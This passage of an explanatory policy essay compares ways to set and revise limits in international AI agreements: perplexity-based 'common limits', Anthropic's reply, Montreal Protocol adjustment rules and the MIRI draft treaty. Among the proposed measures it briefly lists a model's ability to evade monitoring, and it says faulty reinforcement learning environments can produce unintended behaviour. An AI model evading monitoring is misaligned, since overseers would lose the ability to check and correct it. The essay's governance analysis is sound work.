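The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold and does not cover national defence. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. A year after it opened, it did not have the ratifications it needed.

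| Rule | Who can start a change | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | European Commission | No objection from the Parliament or the Council |
| California's definitions | Technology department recommends every year | A new state law |
| Council of Europe convention | Any party, the conference of parties or the Committee of Ministers | Adoption by the Committee and acceptance by every party |

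One government could therefore delay a formal amendment to the convention indefinitely. The conference of parties can also recommend how to interpret the text, much as the BWC's review conferences do. Such recommendations should be enough for broad principles, which new technology seldom contradicts, but they would be a poor way to keep numbers in the text up to date.

The UN has created two bodies that can inform AI rules but cannot change them. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report, which must not prescribe policy. A yearly report is fast by the standards of arms control, but the panel has no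 treaty to advise on and no thresholds to revise. The OPCW's scientific advisers, by contrast, send their findings to governments that can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals.

### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that avoids the main weakness of compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen. Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

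loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model's loss falls as its predictions improve. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half, for example, has a loss of about 0.69. When a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute limit allows models that would previously have needed three times as much compute, while a loss limit remains as strict as before.

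Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, although he did not know which ones. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

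Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one company divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their scores are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

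Worse, loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly three years of progress, including the first models trained to reason at length. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens could explain part of the flat stretch, and the company acknowledges that its test sample was small.

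### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores he used to illustrate the gap left by reinforcement learning:

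| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also argued that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He feared that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

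Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of gaming, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any token containing Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. A company could also switch to a different training objective for good technical reasons, and then nobody could be sure whether it was cheating. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and try to bring out any abilities the company had hidden.

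Larsen and colleagues also expect research to continue while a limit is in place. Developers could save up better methods and apply them all at once when the limit ends, or thieves could steal the methods for a rival. If progress triples effective compute each year, two years of unused progress would multiply it by nine. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because the delay itself has value and companies could tighten a weak standard later, but they would prefer a standard that also restricts progress in training methods. They note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

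The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious of these, because it applies even when every company is honest. It is a reason to add other measures, though. Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as performance.

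These additions would probably go out of date more slowly than a single test score, but outsiders would find them harder to check. To find out how much of a company's research AI performs, they would need to see its internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures on this, its oversight of AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

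## Ways to build updating into an AI agreement

Governments will have to revise whatever measure an AI agreement uses, so drafters must decide who can change it and how. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023, most of which would regulate models trained above a compute threshold. One draft treaty calls for a review at least once a year, while the researchers Heim and Koessler want revisions as often as "every couple of months". No weapons treaty has changed its technical limits that often. Even an unopposed change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals takes about a year.

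### What to fix in the treaty and what to leave open

A framework convention with protocols, like the CCW, would let governments agree on general duties now and negotiate limits on training or chips separately. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos recommend this design because the obligations can be precise where states have the political will and technical knowledge, and looser elsewhere. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a company could move its training to a country that had joined the convention but not the protocol. States also might never agree on any protocols, so Maas and Villalobos would list the planned ones in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating them. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a timetable achieves little if one state can block the mandate to negotiate.

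Drafters could also copy the CWC by banning a purpose in the main text and keeping numerical limits in an annex. A developer that evaded the limits while pursuing the banned purpose would still be breaking the treaty. However, purpose is harder to recognise in AI than in chemistry. Nerve agent in a warhead is clearly meant as a weapon, but a single training run may improve a model's ability both to fix software and to attack it.

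The parties then need a rule for changing the annex. If a change takes effect unless a government objects, the parties save time when nobody disagrees, but one government can block a controversial change. If a qualified majority, such as two thirds, can adopt a change, it can overrule that government, but the government may then leave the agreement. The CWC combines the objection procedure with majority voting.

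### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

Writers on AI agreements also borrow from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Its parties can change the limits on a listed chemical without ratifying anything. UNEP's *Article 2*, the official text on the UN Environment Programme's website, sets out the procedure:

1. Experts assess the scientific, technical and economic evidence.
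2. All parties receive the proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The change binds every party, normally six months after the official notice.

Even a country that voted against an adjustment has to follow it or leave the protocol. The parties have made adjustments at seven meetings (UNEP, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*). They adopted the first on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Most of the changes agreed in December 1995 also took effect after about eight months (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*). In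 2007 the parties used the same procedure to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly in refrigeration.

Adding a new chemical takes longer because it needs an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the London Amendment at the same 1990 meeting as the first adjustments, but it took effect 17 months after them. In an AI treaty, lowering a compute limit would be an adjustment, while extending the limit to the computation a model uses to answer questions would probably need an amendment. The faster adjustment procedure would therefore work best for changes the drafters had foreseen.

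The voting rule would also need care. The ozone treaty originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A similar rule for AI would give a veto to any country with more than half of the world's AI chips. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. An AI treaty could instead require separate majorities of the states that build frontier models and of those that do not. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would still have a veto.

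### Advice, deadlines and early warnings

A standing scientific body could notice before diplomats do that a rule has stopped working. An AI treaty could also let its experts propose changes, which the OPCW's advisers cannot do. That would give governments more reason to fight over who the experts are and whether the experts must all agree, as governments already do in the BWC talks. The researchers Pouget and Dennis suggest several complementary reports by different groups. No single government could easily control them all, though each could quote the report it liked best.

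The parties also need regular reviews and a rule for what happens if a review fails, as the last three NPT conferences did. In most treaties the old text stays in force, but a fixed compute limit becomes looser every year as training methods improve. Drafters could instead make the limit fall automatically unless the parties agreed otherwise. If a limit of 10^24 FLOP fell to a third of its value each year, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. Governments that wanted a looser limit would have to negotiate for one. But if progress in training methods slowed, the schedule would soon prohibit harmless work and give companies a good argument for ending the treaty.

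Incident reports could reveal problems that arise between reviews. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes requiring states to report dangerous AI development and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to share such evidence too, and leaders would have a hotline. The BWC's annual declarations are a poor precedent, since for decades most parties did not submit them. A report on a dangerous training method could also help others copy it, so the treaty would have to limit who could read such reports.

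Miotti's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the higher limit, and a future agency would adjust both. The articles on these reviews and on the agency contain no voting rule, so they don't specify how governments would resolve a disagreement over the limits.

A group of willing states could also act first, as the United States and its allies did with export controls on quantum computers. Trager and colleagues have proposed an organisation that would certify countries that meet international AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, giving them a commercial reason to join. A small group can revise its rules quickly, but one without the United States or China would leave much of the most advanced AI development unregulated.

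### Who could change the limits in the Scher draft

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers rule changes in much more detail. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

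The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s must keep them in monitored facilities. The main text bans work towards superintelligence, and Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build it, so inspectors don't have to prove a developer's purpose.

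An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise a technical body led by a Director-General.

| Change | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to compute limits | Technical body | Either council member |
| Ordinary change to research bans | Technical body, whose research division has a representative from each party | Either council member |
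| Emergency change to compute limits, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or research bans | Director-General, immediately | It lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it |
| Amendment to the main text | Executive Council, by consensus | Either council member |

The draft is unclear about whether the technical body can make ordinary changes itself. Article III has it "propose" them, while Articles IV and XIV let it make them unless they are vetoed. Drafters would have to settle this, because governments often delay when they are unsure. A council member could block a change that needs approval by doing nothing, but a change that only a veto can stop would go ahead if no one acted.

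Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act faster, and they allow for it to expand. But every other party would accept rules that the United States and China could rewrite without its consent.

The research bans are meant to keep the limits effective for longer. They cover new methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the computation needed to train them. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A single advance like that could weaken a limit as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Developers training above 10^22 FLOP would also be limited to methods on an approved list, so they could not use a new method until the technical body had examined it.

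Verifying these bans would be much harder than counting chips. The paper suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough for some new approaches.

### Finke on ending the limits

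The Scher draft has no end date. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax such limits and how a country should be able to leave. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a compute limit, that a country outside the agreement could still build advanced AI, and that the members cannot switch off one another's chips.

None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules for ending commitments mainly cover countries that want to leave before then.

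| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | 2 years, which ends it for everyone |
| BWC | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START nuclear treaty (1991) | 15 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 6 months |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years |
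| Paris climate agreement | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years |

Finke judges conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen.
2. Sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

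A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has precedent, but it is inaccurate because AI will not become safe on a date chosen in advance. A test of progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI would be the most accurate, but it has little precedent, and experts disagree on what it should contain.

Finke therefore recommends an agreement lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since an extension also needs their agreement, the limits would apparently lapse if they agreed on nothing. A government that wanted to resume development could then do so by refusing every proposal. In the Scher draft, by contrast, a deadlock leaves the existing limits in force.

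Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave and resume development before the newcomer caught up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

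Scher and colleagues require a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. They want to protect the remaining members from a country that leaves to race ahead, whereas Finke wants to protect members from an outsider. A government determined to race might ignore these requirements, but the breach would at least give the others a clear warning.

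### One new training method under two agreements

Suppose a company in a member country finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. A limit of 10^24 FLOP now allows a model that would previously have needed 10^25. To keep the limit as strict as before, the parties must lower it to 10^23.

Under the Scher draft, a company must submit its code before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so a company that follows the rules would probably reveal the method before using it on a large scale. Inspectors would see that the method was not on the approved list, and the Director-General could lower the limit the same day. After 30 days, either the United States or China could let the old limit return, but the method would stay off the approved list.

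A company that hid the method would be a bigger problem. The authors estimate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. With the new method, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 73 days. Restoring the two-year delay would mean cutting the allowance to one or two chips, and the authors already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

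Suppose instead that a larger group of countries puts the same limit in an annex, with a scientific panel, yearly meetings and Montreal's rules for adjustments. Nobody reads the company's code in advance, so the panel learns about the method from an incident report or infers it from an unexpectedly capable model. A government then has to submit a proposal six months before a meeting, and the new limit takes effect six months after the official notice. This process takes at least a year, and about two if the proposal just misses the deadline for the next meeting. If other improvements continued to triple effective compute each year, the limit of 10^23 would by then be three to nine times too loose.

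| | Scher draft | Treaty with Montreal's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Inspectors, before a large declared run | The company or the scientific panel, probably after training |
| Who decides | Director-General, then the United States and China | All parties |
| Time until a lower limit applies | Same day, for 30 days | 1 to 2 years after the discovery |
| Who can block it | Either the United States or China | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries |
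| If nobody agrees | Old limit returns | Old limit continues |

The Scher draft is much faster than Montreal's rules, but one government can undo a change within a month. Under Montreal's rules, no single country can veto a change as long as each group has at least three voting members, but the process is too slow to respond to a sudden advance. Drafters could combine the two by keeping an emergency limit in force until all the parties have voted on it.

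### Objections and replies

The United States and China may refuse to let an official or a majority of other countries restrict their AI companies for a year or more. Governments have accepted majority votes under the CWC and the ozone treaty, but neither covers a technology that the largest powers consider central to their military and economic strength. The vetoes in the Scher draft would make the draft easier to accept, but would also allow the kind of deadlock seen in the CCW. A 30-day emergency power seems the most realistic form of delegation, because a government gives up little by allowing it.

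Some critics doubt that governments would accept limits of this kind. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and says a crisis or a near miss could bring about the change. Such shifts do happen, as when the Pentagon reversed its position on blinding lasers, but that gives no reason to expect one on AI by any particular date.

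A procedure that makes rules easy to update can also make them easy to loosen, as the American reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip showed. Miotti's proposed agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, so it would judge the success of its own research. Drafters could let a majority tighten a limit but require consensus to relax it. A limit that was too strict would then be hard to correct, and governments that foresaw this might not join.

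The comparison with weapons has a more basic weakness, because private companies develop general-purpose AI and sell it to the public. An army can manage without blinding lasers, but limiting AI could delay new medicines and cost companies a great deal of money. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. Governments already control dangerous civilian industries, for example by inspecting chemical plants and keeping resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent than most weapons treaties because it restricted ordinary commercial products. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, while a more capable general model has no obvious substitute.

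Verification may matter more than updating. Wasil and colleagues put it first among their lessons from five security agreements. Under New START, the American and Russian commission that handled technical questions stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia halted inspections in 2022. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other, and updating the treaty would not have helped. An AI agreement needs inspectors, but they also need a current rule to check. In the example of the new training method, an inspector who only counted operations would correctly report that a dangerous run was legal.

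Early rules can also lock in mistakes, as the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software did for several years. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and chips will spread to more places in the meantime. They suggest starting with disclosures and tests of verification before setting binding limits. That would let governments find some errors while they were still easy to correct. An expiry date like Finke's would also remove bad rules, but developers who expected the limits to end could spend the final years preparing to scale up immediately afterward.
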